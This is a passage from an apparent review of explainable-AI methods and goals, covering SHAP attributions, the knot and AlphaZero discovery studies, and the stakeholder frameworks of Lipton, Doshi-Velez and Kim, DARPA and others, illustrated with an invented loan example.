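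Later readers have pointed out the same gap. The blog Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice (2020) credits Cox and Efron with noticing that Breiman's essay neglected causes. *The Two Cultures*, a retrospective written 20 years after the essay, argues that Breiman mistook one component of science for the whole by putting prediction before explanation.

### Shapley values and SHAP

Permutation importance is global, since it gives each feature one number for the whole model. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP, which divides a single prediction among its features. They wrote in the introduction that interpreting predictions correctly produces appropriate trust, shows how to improve a model, and helps people understand the process being modelled, and they offered SHAP values for all three purposes.

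The numbers are Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 as a fair way to divide a team's winnings. Imagine the players joining the team one at a time, and credit each with the amount by which the winnings rise when they join. This amount can depend on who joined earlier, so a player's Shapley value is the average over every possible order. In SHAP, the players are features, and the winnings are the model's expected output given the features known so far:

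v(S) = E[f(z) | features in S have the applicant's values]

φᵢ = Σ over S of [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! ÷ M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here f is the model, z is a case drawn from the data, M is the number of features, and φᵢ is the contribution of feature i. The sum runs over every set S of the other features, including the empty set. The fraction in front is the share of feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i.

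For the refused applicant, who earns 40,000 and has missed one payment, suppose this time that the average applicant earns 50,000 and has missed 0.5 payments. The expected scores are:

| Known about the applicant | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −2 + 2.5 − 0.5 = 0 |
| Income only | −2 + 2 − 0.5 = −0.5 |
| Missed payments only | −2 + 2.5 − 1 = −0.5 |
| Both | −2 + 2 − 1 = −1 |

Learning the income lowers the expected score by 0.5 whether it comes first or second, and so does learning about the missed payment. Each feature therefore contributes −0.5, and together they account for the whole drop from 0 to −1. These numbers depend on the comparison group, as do the reasons in a refusal notice.

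The table also assumes that the features are independent, meaning that knowing one doesn't help predict another. In the second row, the applicant's income is known, but the calculation still uses the average of 0.5 missed payments. If people with lower incomes tend to miss more payments, the expected number for someone who earns 40,000 should be higher. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the correct conditional averages, but suggested assuming independence to make the calculation easier.

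"A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions" proved that, for a given way of treating unknown features, Shapley values are the only additive attributions with three properties. The contributions add up exactly to the prediction. Features missing from the case get zero. If the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before, whichever other features are known, that feature's contribution does not fall. The paper also showed that LIME's regression can produce Shapley values if its weighting is changed. The new weighting favors altered copies of the case that keep nearly all or nearly none of their parts, whereas LIME itself gives little weight to copies that keep nearly none.

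The proof makes SHAP a principled way to divide up a prediction, but the economist cannot use it to determine whether the division reflects anything about borrowers. The proof also does not settle how to treat the unknown features.

### True to the model or true to the data

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) compares two ways of filling in unknown features. The interventional method draws their values from the whole population, regardless of the known features. The observational method draws values that fit the known features. The two methods agree if the features are independent, but can differ sharply if the features are correlated.

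Suppose that the lender also records overdrafts, which its formula ignores, and that every applicant has exactly as many overdrafts as missed payments. Suppose too that income is unrelated to either. The refused applicant's contributions are then:

| Feature | Interventional | Observational |
|---|---|---|
| Income | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Missed payments | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| Overdrafts | 0 | −0.25 |

Under the observational method, anyone who learns the number of overdrafts also learns the number of missed payments. The method therefore assigns the full −0.5 to whichever of the two comes first, and each comes first in half of the orders.

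An engineer repairing the formula needs the interventional numbers, because changing the overdrafts would not change the score. Chen and colleagues call these numbers true to the model. The observational numbers, which they call true to the data, are more useful to the economist. She cannot tell from the records whether overdrafts or missed payments matter more, and the formula's reliance on missed payments may be an accident of training. If she used the interventional numbers, she would drop overdrafts from her study for no good reason.

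Chen and colleagues found the same effect in health data on 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years and left out body mass index. The interventional method gave body mass index no credit, but the observational method gave it some, because it was correlated with features the model used.

They then tested both methods on two tasks. For the first, they trained a model on loans from the website LendingClub and ranked each applicant's features by their Shapley values. They set up to ten features to their averages, in order of rank, and measured how far the predicted risk of default fell. It fell much further with the interventional ranking. This was almost certain, since for a linear model a feature's interventional value is exactly the change in output from setting it to its average.

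The second task imitated a search for genes that affect how leukaemia responds to a drug. The researchers took real measurements of 1,000 genes from patients, chose 40 genes at random as the true causes, and simulated a drug response by adding up the measurements of those 40 and some noise. They trained a lasso model, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. Ranking genes by observational values found more of the 40 true causes than ranking by interventional values, and both did better than chance.

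The elastic net, a form of regression that spreads weight across correlated features, did about as well with interventional values as the lasso did with observational ones. It took seconds to fit, while the observational calculation for the lasso took six hours. A scientist may therefore be better off choosing a suitable model than using an elaborate explanation to make up for an unsuitable one.

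The gene experiment shows that spreading credit can help a biologist decide which genes to test. It is weaker evidence that attributions reveal causes, because every true cause in the simulation was among the 1,000 measured genes. The simulation had no hidden factor like the extra care that made asthma look protective. With such a factor, observational values would mislead too, because they would reflect the correlation it produced.

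The choice also does not depend only on whether the goal is debugging or discovery. Chen and colleagues note that an auditor might use observational values to check whether a model that excludes a sensitive feature relies on it indirectly. *Epistemic values in feature importance methods* (2021) criticises their view that being true to the model is best for most applications, arguing that this view separates a model from the context in which it is used and makes its effects on people harder to assess. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice as controversial.

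### From an attribution to a theorem about knots

In mathematics, researchers can sometimes prove that a pattern found by a model is real. Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021) did this for knots, which are closed loops in three-dimensional space, in *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*. An invariant is a quantity that is the same for any two equivalent knots. Some invariants are geometric and others algebraic, and mathematicians knew of few connections between the two kinds. The team suspected that a knot's geometry could predict its signature, an algebraic invariant that is a whole number.

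They trained a neural network to predict the signature from about a dozen geometric invariants. It was right for 78% of the knots held back from training, compared with a baseline of 25%. This suggested that a relationship existed, but not what it was. The researchers then measured how sensitive the network was to each input:

rᵢ = average over all knots of |∂L ÷ ∂xᵢ|

Here xᵢ is an input and L is the loss, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce. Three inputs stood out. Two were the real and imaginary parts of the meridional translation μ, a complex number, and the third was the longitudinal translation λ. To check this, the team trained a new network on only those three inputs, and it did as well as the original.

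The mathematicians then combined the three inputs into a new quantity with a geometric meaning, which they named the natural slope:

slope(K) = real part of (λ ÷ μ)

The signature turned out to be roughly half the slope. A linear model that used only the slope was right 78% of the time, as often as the network, which suggests that the network had learned little about the signature beyond its relationship to the slope.

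The team's first conjecture was that the gap between the slope and twice the signature could never exceed a limit set by the knot's volume. Several large datasets supported it, but it was false. The mathematicians constructed about 36,000 unusual knots to look for exceptions and found some. They then proved a revised version:

|2σ(K) − slope(K)| ≤ c × vol(K) ÷ inj(K)³

Here σ is the signature, vol is the volume, c is a constant, and inj is the injectivity radius, another input that the network had been fairly sensitive to. *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots* (2021) shows that the theorem would fail without the injectivity radius.

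Davis (2021), in *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition*, thinks people have exaggerated the network's role. The network singled out three inputs from a list the mathematicians had chosen, and the mathematicians did the rest. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) uses the case to teach how machine learning can help with problems too high-dimensional for human intuition. Davis argues that this problem, with only twelve inputs and a simple relationship, was not one of them, and that ordinary statistics would probably have found the relationship.

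His criticism casts convincing doubt on the need for a neural network, but not on the use of attribution, which led the team to a true and previously unknown statement about knots. Davis is more impressed by a second result in the same paper, from representation theory. The inputs were graphs with as many as 362,880 nodes, and attribution highlighted a type of edge that the mathematicians had not expected to matter. They used this clue to prove another theorem.

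Mathematics suits this method unusually well. The team could generate millions of knots, including strange ones designed to break a conjecture, and a proof settled the matter. The economist studying why borrowers default cannot generate new borrowers to test her explanation, and she cannot confirm it with a proof.

### Teaching grandmasters from AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a chess program from Google DeepMind, became stronger than any human by playing against itself. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers found many human concepts in AlphaZero's neural network, though it had never seen a human game. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that people did not already have.

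The researchers represented a concept as a direction in the network's activations, the numbers that its internal units produce for a position. Before it moves, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations. The researchers compared the line of play it preferred with inferior lines, and searched for a direction along which the preferred line scored higher throughout. They favoured directions that used as few units as possible. To find advanced ideas, they focused on positions where two late versions of AlphaZero chose different moves.

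Most of the directions they found were of no use, so they applied two filters. The first tested whether a concept could be taught. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right moves in positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on others. This removed 97.6% of the concepts. The second kept a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct it better than patterns from human games, which removed 27.1% of those remaining.

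Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the concepts. Each solved puzzles based on three or four of them, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody gave them a verbal description of any concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's:

| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying |
|---|---|---|
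| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened Black's king, then retreated the bishop to the same square. The weakness made it possible to sacrifice the queen a few moves later for a long-term advantage. The grandmasters described some of the ideas as new or "not natural".

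This comes close to meeting Michie's ultra-strong criterion, except that the experiment had no comparison group that studied only the data. Schut and colleagues made a similar comparison for the earlier version of AlphaZero, which learned more from positions chosen for a concept than from random ones. The grandmasters may have improved only because they became more willing to look for surprising moves. Their performance improved on only eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The researchers call the study a proof of concept, which seems right given that it had four participants and about a hundred answers.

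### Whether opaque models can give understanding

Nobody traced the knot network's calculations from input to output, and the grandmasters never saw AlphaZero's weights. Philosophers disagree about whether people can understand the world through a model they cannot follow. *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (Sullivan, 2022) argues that opacity alone does not prevent such understanding. One of its examples is a model that predicts illnesses such as schizophrenia and severe diabetes more accurately than competing models. In Sullivan's view, the main obstacle is link uncertainty, a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon it models. Scientists need a general idea of which features the model relies on, and then independent evidence that those features matter.

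The earlier cases mostly support her. The rule about asthma was completely readable, yet it misled anyone who did not know how hospitals treated asthma patients. The knot network was opaque, but the proof removed all doubt about the link between its most important inputs and the signature. In *Do ML models represent their targets?*, Sullivan compares machine-learning models to the highly idealised toy models that scientists already use. A toy model can be useful even though it barely resembles its subject.

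One objection is that the explanation may come entirely from the independent evidence. The proof shows why the signature and the slope are related, and researchers used the network only to decide where to look. If understanding a phenomenon means being able to say why it happens, a scientist who has only an accurate model and a list of influential features does not yet understand it. Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, questions the comparison with toy models and instead treats machine-learning models as phenomenological models, which describe how measurable quantities vary together but not the mechanism that connects them.

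*Automated Discoveries, Understanding, and Semantic Opacity* (2022) raises a different problem with models that look for patterns in unlabeled data. Translating such a pattern into scientific terms can require theories about the subject that scientists hoped the model would help them understand. Explanation methods do little to help, because the missing knowledge is about the world. Similarly, the researchers in the chess study could see which positions shared a concept but struggled to say what the concept was.

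Some researchers avoid the dispute by making no claim about a model's hidden mechanisms. Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box*, propose building a readable surrogate that must match every recorded output of the model and be revised whenever it fails. They call the surrogate a scientific theory, but it describes only the model's behaviour.

To reduce link uncertainty, the economist has to look beyond the lender's model. She might find borrowers who missed a payment only because their bank's computers failed, and compare them with similar customers of other banks. If the borrowers who missed a payment defaulted no more often than the others, missed payments are probably a sign of financial trouble rather than a cause of it. The attribution would still be useful because it gave her a reason to make the comparison.

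## General lists of goals, 2016 to 2018

Researchers had mostly designed explanation methods for particular uses. Breiman wanted to learn about nature from random forests, and Caruana wanted to stop hospitals from sending asthma patients home. Between 2016 and 2018, several papers gathered such aims into general lists.

### Lipton's five motives

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* criticizes the many papers that called a model interpretable without defining the word or explaining what the property was for. After reviewing the literature, Lipton concluded that the term had no settled meaning and that claims about it had only a "quasi-scientific character". He rejected the alternative explanation that everyone agreed on a definition nobody had written down.

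In "The Mythos of Model Interpretability" (2016), Zachary Lipton found five motives in papers on interpretability. People wanted to trust a model, to learn about causes, to know whether a model would still work when conditions changed (transferability), to get more useful information than a prediction alone (informativeness), and to check that decisions were fair and ethical.

Lipton argued that if trust means confidence that a model predicts well, a good test score is enough and an explanation adds nothing. But trust might also mean willingness to hand over control, and that depends on which cases the model gets wrong as well as how many. People lose nothing by letting a model decide if it errs only where they would err too, but someone should keep watching a model that errs on cases people find easy.

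To illustrate informativeness, Lipton imagines a doctoral student who asks her adviser where to submit a paper. If the adviser only names a conference, the student cannot combine the adviser's knowledge with her own. On fairness, he points out that people who contest a decision need an explanation whose claims they could show to be false, and a way to change the decision if they succeed. He found little published work on this.

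Lipton thought all five motives arose from "a mismatch between the formal objectives of supervised learning" and the real consequences of using the model. The usual measures of a model need only its predictions and the right answers, so someone who also wants an explanation must care about something these measures miss. An employer, for instance, may want a hiring program to respect ethics and the law as well as to find productive workers, but nobody knows how to express ethics as a quantity that a computer can maximise.

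This gives a simple test of whether a request for an explanation has a purpose. The invented lender trains its model to predict repayment. A regulator who suspects discrimination has a reason to ask for an explanation, because a discriminatory model can predict repayment well. A manager who cares only about the error rate doesn't need one, because the lender can measure that directly. But the test shows only that the training objective omits something, and an explanation may not be the best remedy. Lipton suggests that better objectives could remove some mismatches. If refusing a good borrower costs the lender more than the training objective accounts for, the lender can give that mistake more weight in training.

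Lipton also questioned the common claim that linear models are interpretable and neural networks are not. A model might be transparent because a person can work through the whole calculation, because each part has a plain meaning, or because training provably reaches a single solution. Linear models have the third property, but a linear model with thousands of inputs lacks the first, and one whose inputs are complicated combinations of other measurements lacks the second. Lipton therefore asked researchers to state which meaning they intended. He also asked those proposing a post-hoc method to state its objective and give evidence that the method achieves it.

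### Incomplete problems and uncertain ones

Doshi-Velez and Kim reached a similar conclusion in 2017 by asking when people can do without explanations. The systems that sort letters by postcode, choose online advertisements and keep aircraft from colliding don't give any. People can do without them either because mistakes have no serious consequences or because the problem has been studied so well, and the system tested so thoroughly in real use, that people trust it even though it is imperfect.

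Elsewhere, they argue, the need for an explanation comes from incompleteness, meaning that people have not managed to write down everything they want from the system. They describe five such situations:

- A scientist wants knowledge, but cannot fully specify in advance what would count as knowledge.
- Engineers cannot list every situation in which a complex system might be unsafe.
- A lender wants to be fair, but its idea of fairness is too abstract to put into code.
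- A clinical program aims to lower cholesterol and ignores whether patients will stick to the treatment.
- Two aims, such as privacy and accurate prediction, compete, and nobody knows exactly how much of one costs how much of the other.

Incompleteness differs from uncertainty. An estimate of a missile's position may be uncertain, but engineers can calculate the likely error and allow for it. A lender with few records can also put a margin of error on its estimate of how often borrowers default. But if the lender has never considered whether its model penalises people who recently changed their surname, no margin of error covers that possibility, and collecting more records of the same kind would not make the lender think of it. An explanation that listed "recent change of name" among the reasons for a refusal might alert the lender to the problem.

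The argument also implies that the need for explanations can shrink. Doshi-Velez and Kim note that privacy and fairness researchers had turned some of their criteria into formal definitions, and could then make progress without interpretability. Where no definition exists, an explanation can at best reveal the gap, and someone still has to recognise it. The asthma rule, for example, was useful because the project's doctors knew how hospitals treated asthma patients.

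### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim wrote that researchers largely judged interpretability by the standard of "you'll know it when you see it", and they proposed three kinds of test instead.

An application-grounded test has real users do the real task, such as doctors using an explanation to diagnose patients. The researchers recommend using explanations written by people as a baseline. A human-grounded test uses a simplified task and often lay participants, who are cheaper and easier to find than doctors. Participants might choose the better of two explanations, predict a model's output from an explanation and an input, or say what change to the input would produce a different output. A functionally-grounded test involves no people and measures a proxy, such as the depth of a decision tree. It is appropriate mainly when earlier experiments have shown that people can use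 that kind of model.

Craven and Shavlik's tests of TREPAN were functionally grounded, because the two measured the trees' accuracy, fidelity and size without having people use the trees. LIME's studies with crowdworkers and students were human-grounded, because the participants judged or improved classifiers in simplified versions of an engineer's work.

Doshi-Velez and Kim ask researchers to match their claims to their tests. Someone who has produced shorter rule lists can claim that the lists are shorter, but needs an experiment with doctors to claim that they improve diagnosis. Simpler tests are worth running only if they predict the results of tests on the real task, and they may not always do so. In the apartment experiments, for instance, seeing the small model's weights helped people predict its output, a human-grounded test, but did not help them decide when to follow it.

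Doshi-Velez and Kim imagined a large grid for finding out which proxies suit which uses. Its rows would be real tasks, its columns would be explanation methods, and each cell would hold the method's measured performance on the task. A program could then search the grid for factors that make a method work, such as how much time the user has. They admitted that filling the grid would take a lot of resources, since every cell requires an experiment in a real application.

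### Two lists of four

Samek, Wiegand and Müller (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, gave four reasons for explaining a model: to verify it, to improve it, to learn from it, and to comply with legislation. Their example of learning from a model is AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. It beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 with the help of a move that the Go expert Fan Hui said he had never seen a human play.

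The same paper compares gradient-based and relevance-propagation maps for image classifiers. The researchers replaced small patches of each picture with random values, starting with those the map marked as most important, and recorded how quickly the classifier's score fell. Over 5,040 images, the score fell much faster with relevance propagation. This result is good evidence that relevance propagation was better at finding the pixels the network used. But the test was a functionally-grounded test of fidelity, and it did not measure whether either map helped anyone verify a model, improve one, learn from one or comply with a law.

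The gap between stated goals and tests persisted. *Are model explanations useful in practice* (Chen and Talwalkar, 2023) reports that explanations did not help with detecting fraud or matching papers to peer reviewers. Chen and Talwalkar point out that designers typically optimise methods for narrow technical objectives that have little to do with the methods' claimed uses.

*Peeking Inside the Black-Box* (2018), a survey by Adadi and Berrada, also lists four reasons for explanations: to justify, to control, to improve and to discover. *The role of causality in explainable artificial intelligence* (2023) summarises them as follows. Justifying means showing that a particular decision did not result from bias. Controlling means understanding a system well enough to find its flaws, improving means making it more accurate or efficient, and discovering means learning relationships and patterns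 from it.

Later writers adopted this list but divided it differently. *Opening the Black-Box* (2024), a review of explanation methods for satellite and aerial data, links justification to legal compliance. Molnar's *Goals of Interpretability* combines control and improvement, and broadens justification to include officials who must decide whether to act on a forecast and regulators who must approve a medical device.

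Molnar's own example shows how one project can have several goals. He entered a competition to predict water supply, and a measure of feature importance ranked snow in the surrounding mountains first, so he looked for better snow data, which helped improve the model. The competition also required reports explaining each forecast to hydrologists and officials, who might have to ration water because of it.

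### The DARPA programme

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, turned a list of goals into a research programme. According to Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021), the agency planned the programme in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016) presented it to prospective applicants with six questions a user might have about a system. Two are why the system did what it did and why it didn't do something else, and MYCIN could already answer versions of both. Three more, about when the system works, when it fails and when to trust it, concern its general reliability, which a trace of a single decision can't show. The last is how the user can correct a mistake.

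DARPA wanted to help end users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. The users it had in mind were intelligence analysts who have to decide which of a program's recommendations are false alarms, and operators who decide which missions to give an autonomous vehicle.

In *DARPA’s Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha describe 11 teams that built systems for these users and a twelfth that studied the psychology of explanation. Some teams altered neural networks to learn features people could name. Others trained models with a readable structure, or approximated black boxes with readable models, as LIME does. The planned evaluation would compare people who received full, partial or no explanations, and include a conventional system as a control. It would measure users' satisfaction, their ability to predict the system's behaviour, their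 task performance, and whether they knew when to trust the system.

Gunning's original plan also included finding and correcting errors, but only as "extra credit". Gunning and Aha did not include it in the main table of measures they published in 2019. In 1973, by contrast, Gorry had wanted explanations so that experts could correct a program's steps.

Turek summarised the results for DARPA in *Explainable AI (XAI)*. The programme's studies had 12,700 participants, 10,800 of them unsupervised, for example online. Users preferred systems that explained their decisions. Explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for people to need them, and the effort of interpreting an explanation could make performance worse.

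Turek also reports that explanations helped more when the system was wrong. Bansal and colleagues had found the opposite on beer reviews and logic questions. The tasks may explain the difference. But Turek gives no figures for this finding, so the beer-review experiment is the stronger evidence.

In one of the programme's medical studies, a system explained its diagnoses of pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, by showing radiologists example scans. The radiologists could predict the system's answers better than they could predict whether the patient had the condition. Being able to predict the answers would help a developer test the system, but it is no evidence that the radiologists had become better at diagnosis.

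Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021), who worked on the programme, listed as their first lesson that designers must tailor explanations closely to the situation. DARPA had hoped to produce a portfolio of techniques for future designers. This lesson suggests that designers who use a technique from the portfolio will still have to adapt and test it for each use.

### What persisted, what disappeared and what was new

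The table compares these lists with the two older ones. Some entries would fit in more than one column. A dash means the list has no separate entry for that goal.

| List | Deciding whether to rely on a system | Finding and fixing faults | Learning about the world | Fairness and law | Teaching users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buchanan and Shortliffe (1984) | Acceptance; persuasion | Understanding; debugging | – | – | Education |
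| Craven (1996) | Validation; explaining single cases | Improving accuracy; refinement | Discovery | – | – |
| Lipton (2016) | Trust; informativeness | Transferability | Causality | Fair and ethical decisions | – |
| Gunning, for DARPA (2016) | Understanding; appropriate trust; effective management | Correcting errors, as an extra | – | – | – |
| Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) | – | Safety; mismatched objectives | Scientific understanding | Ethics | – |
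| Samek and colleagues (2017) | Verification | Improvement | Learning from the system | Compliance with legislation | – |
| *Peeking Inside the Black-Box* (2018) | – | Control; improvement | Discovery | Justification | – |

Finding faults is the only goal on every list. Reliance is nearly as common, since the two lists that omit it come from papers that discuss trust elsewhere. Discovery became a goal when models began to learn from data, and only DARPA's list leaves it out.

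Education disappeared as a goal of explanation after 1984. Samek and colleagues mention that students want to follow their teachers' reasoning, but suggest that such social uses of explanation may matter less for technical systems. Their goal of learning from the system is different, because they hoped specialists would learn something new, while MYCIN's developers hoped to teach users what specialists already knew. The older goal may have been lost because a model trained on examples has no expert's account of the subject to pass on.

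Persuasion also disappeared by name, perhaps because persuading users to accept every answer conflicts with the appropriate trust that DARPA wanted.

Fairness and legal duty were new to these lists, although American law had required lenders since 1977 to tell applicants why they were refused credit. European law seems to have prompted the additions. Lipton cites Goodman and Flaxman's paper on the "right to explanation", as do Doshi-Velez and Kim. Samek and colleagues present that right as settled law, although Wachter and others were disputing it.

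### Whose goal, and which comes first

People who want explanations to support "trust" may disagree about who should benefit. *Questioning the AI* (2020), based on interviews with people working on AI products, distinguishes helping users trust a system appropriately from simply increasing their trust. It notes that product teams often worry about users who trust a system too little, and want explanations to improve adoption. For such a team, "trust" means something close to persuasion, a goal no longer on the lists. A loan officer and the company that sells her a scoring model could both say they want explanations for trust. But when the model is wrong, she needs an explanation that makes her doubt it, and the company may prefer one that doesn't.

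The lists also don't rank their goals. Lipton warns that using transparent models to win doctors' trust might conflict with the longer-term goal of better health care, if a black box would make better predictions. He adds that demands for transparency sometimes reflect only an institution's bias against new methods. Rudin would answer that an equally accurate readable model usually exists for data like patients' records. But the pneumonia researchers in the 1990s did not have one, so they had to choose between accuracy and the ability to find faults, and an unranked list containing both goals would not have helped them decide.

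Explaining a credit score can help the applicant but hurt the lender. An applicant who learns that the score depends on the ratio of debt to available credit can improve it by asking for a higher credit limit and spending as before. This can help the applicant get a loan, but the score may then be a worse guide for the loan officer who relies on it to judge whether people will repay.

Doshi-Velez and Kim accept that people may have to settle such conflicts case by case, which leaves open who should do so. *Reviewing the Need for Explainable Artificial Intelligence (xAI)* (2020) examined the debates about why AI needs explaining and concluded that researchers should study how well different explanations meet the needs of different stakeholders (people and groups with an interest in a system).

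## From goals to stakeholders

A list of goals doesn't specify who holds each one. Researchers began to ask this partly because of *Explainable AI*, in which Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017) argued that most AI researchers were designing explanations to suit themselves. In their view, the people who understood the models best were deciding what counted as a good explanation, and the intended users had little say. They adapted this argument from *The Inmates Are Running the Asylum*, in which Alan Cooper blames badly designed software on programmers who make the design decisions and build what would suit themselves.

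As evidence, Miller and colleagues scanned the reading list for a 2017 workshop on explainable AI, which its organisers had compiled from researchers' suggestions. Of the 17 papers they judged to be on topic, 11 cited no experimental research on how people explain things, and only one built its method on such research. Of the 14 papers that had something to evaluate, only four used data from human behaviour. They describe the scan as illustrative, and its citation counts are an imperfect guide to usefulness. LIME, for example, scored zero for citations, although Ribeiro and colleagues had tested it on people.

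The complaint is strengthened by a finding from psychology and philosophy that people who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened rather than something else. An applicant who asks why the lender refused the loan may mean "rather than approving it", "rather than offering me a smaller one" or "rather than refusing my neighbour, who earns the same". The missed payment explains why the lender did not approve the loan. It explains why the lender refused the applicant rather than the neighbour only if the neighbour has missed no payments, and it does not explain why the lender did not offer a smaller loan. Choosing the right explanation therefore requires knowing which comparison the person has in mind.

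Miller and colleagues also report that people prefer simple explanations even over more probable ones, and suggest that simpler explanations may be more useful when the main goal is to establish trust. That advice is risky because a simple explanation that people readily accept may also lead them to accept a wrong answer.

In *Policy alone is probably not the solution*, Nahar, Omar and colleagues (2025) tested how developers explain a system to other people. Their 194 participants were graduate students, many with experience in data science or software engineering. Each spent about eight hours explaining a device that grades diabetic eye disease from images. They had to describe the device in general for readers such as nurses and explain a single diagnosis for readers such as patients.

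The researchers judged that 88% of the solutions would probably baffle anyone without machine learning expertise. Nearly half of the explanations of a single diagnosis highlighted parts of the image without describing what the highlighting meant. One student printed the SHAP values for the top row of pixels as a list of numbers. A written policy that required plain language made little difference. When the researchers graded a later class on following the policy, students included more of the required items, but most explanations remained just as hard to understand. One of the few good ones told the patient what the scan had found, warned that it could lead to blindness, and advised seeing an eye specialist urgently.

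This supports the complaint about developers' habits, though the students had learned mainly technical methods such as LIME and had no access to a clinic. The evidence is also limited because the researchers judged the explanations themselves and did not test them with nurses or patients.

### Six roles around one system

Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, define interpretability in relation to a particular person or machine, as how far they can take in and use the information a system provides. The lender's formula can therefore be interpretable to an engineer but not to an applicant. They name six roles:

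- Creators own or build the system, and want to improve it.
- Operators enter the data and receive the output, and want to pass on useful information.
- Executors make the decision, and want to make it well.
- Decision subjects are the people affected, who may want to understand, challenge or change the decision.
- Data subjects are the people whose records trained the model, and may want to protect their privacy.
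- Examiners audit or investigate the system.

Most of the older goals can be matched to at least one of these roles. Debugging matters mainly to creators and appropriate reliance mainly to executors, while legal compliance matters to both decision subjects and examiners. Data subjects have a concern that the earlier lists barely covered. A past borrower, for example, may object to the lender using her record to refuse other people, and may want to know what would happen if she had it deleted. Deleting it would not change a neural network's behavior until the lender retrained it, but could immediately change the behavior of a model that compares each applicant directly with stored cases.

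The economist doesn't clearly fit any of the six roles in this scheme. She neither builds the model nor decides on loans, and none of the roles is defined by the goal of learning about the world.

In their own loan example, Tomsett and colleagues treat customer-facing staff as operators and the senior employees who set the lending rules as executors. The loan officer in the invented case is both, because she can overrule the score. A clerk who only announces the result needs reasons to pass on, but the officer also needs to know when the score is likely to be wrong.

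Examiners investigate past decisions, so they need either the explanations the lender stored at the time or a system that still behaves as it did then. If the lender has retrained its model since refusing the applicant, an explanation of the new model may be useless as evidence about the refusal. Tomsett and colleagues warn that preserving old behaviour could require a lot of resources for models that update continuously.

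### Builders, theorists, critics and users

*Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (Preece, Harborne and colleagues, 2018), by much the same team, groups people by community. It traces the main division, between developers who test a system and users who have to trust it, to expert systems, whose records of their reasoning served both groups badly.

Preece and colleagues distinguish two more groups of stakeholders. Theorists try to advance the field by studying how AI systems, especially neural networks, work. This resembles the older goal of scientific understanding, except that theorists study the network itself, while the economist studies borrowers. Ethicists, who include lawyers, journalists and policymakers as well as computer scientists, want assurance that systems are fair and accountable.

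Preece and colleagues then connect these groups to the distinction in software engineering between verification, which checks that a system is built correctly, and validation, which checks that it meets the needs it was built for. They suggest that developers and theorists care more about verification, and so favour methods that look inside a model. Users and ethicists care more about validation, for which post-hoc explanations are often useful.

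The distinction fits the pneumonia model, which was built correctly for forecasting but was the wrong system for deciding whom to send home. Its link to particular methods is weaker, as Preece and colleagues partly concede when they warn that they may be overgeneralising. Doctors recognised the asthma problem by reading a rule, so a transparent method served validation, and developers commonly use LIME, a post-hoc method.

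The user community is also very broad. In an example about an insurer, it includes the staff who operate a tool, the company's director and the clients. A loan officer and a refused applicant would both be users, although the officer wants to know whether to rely on the score and the applicant may want to overturn the refusal.

Preece and colleagues propose a single explanation with three linked layers to serve several groups at once. The bottom layer traces what the model did, the middle layer justifies the result in meaningful terms, and the top layer gives assurance about the system's wider behaviour. For the refused applicant, the trace would be the sum −2 + 2 − 1 = −1. The justification would be that low income and a missed payment make repayment less likely. The assurance might be a set of tests in which changing an applicant's sex never changed the decision.

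### From an explanation to a satisfied desideratum

Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021), in *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, reviewed more than 100 publications and compiled 29 desiderata, or things people want from a system that explanations are supposed to help secure. They assigned these to five classes of people: users, developers, affected parties, regulators and deployers. A deployer decides where to use a system, as when a hospital manager installs a diagnostic program.

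This list includes all the older goals. It also includes acceptance, one of Buchanan and Shortliffe's five reasons for making expert systems explain themselves, but Langer and colleagues assign it to deployers. Most of the publications claimed that explanations would help with a desideratum, but few had evidence.

Langer and colleagues argue that an explanation satisfies a desideratum through a chain:

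method → information → understanding → satisfied desideratum

Suppose that the refused applicant's missed payment really belongs to another customer, and that the applicant wants a fair decision.

**From method to information.** The lender's method must produce information that is relevant to the problem. A counterfactual that mentions only income would not help the applicant discover the error. The lender could use another method, combine several, or let the applicant ask further questions. A loan officer could also explain the decision, but this creates another chain inside the first, because she has to understand the refusal before she can explain it.

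**From information to understanding.** People may not understand an explanation even when it contains the right information. Their understanding depends on their knowledge, purpose, available time and stress. Technical detail that helps an expert developer may confuse a beginner. Researchers can test understanding by asking people to describe how the system works, predict its output, or name a change that would alter the result.

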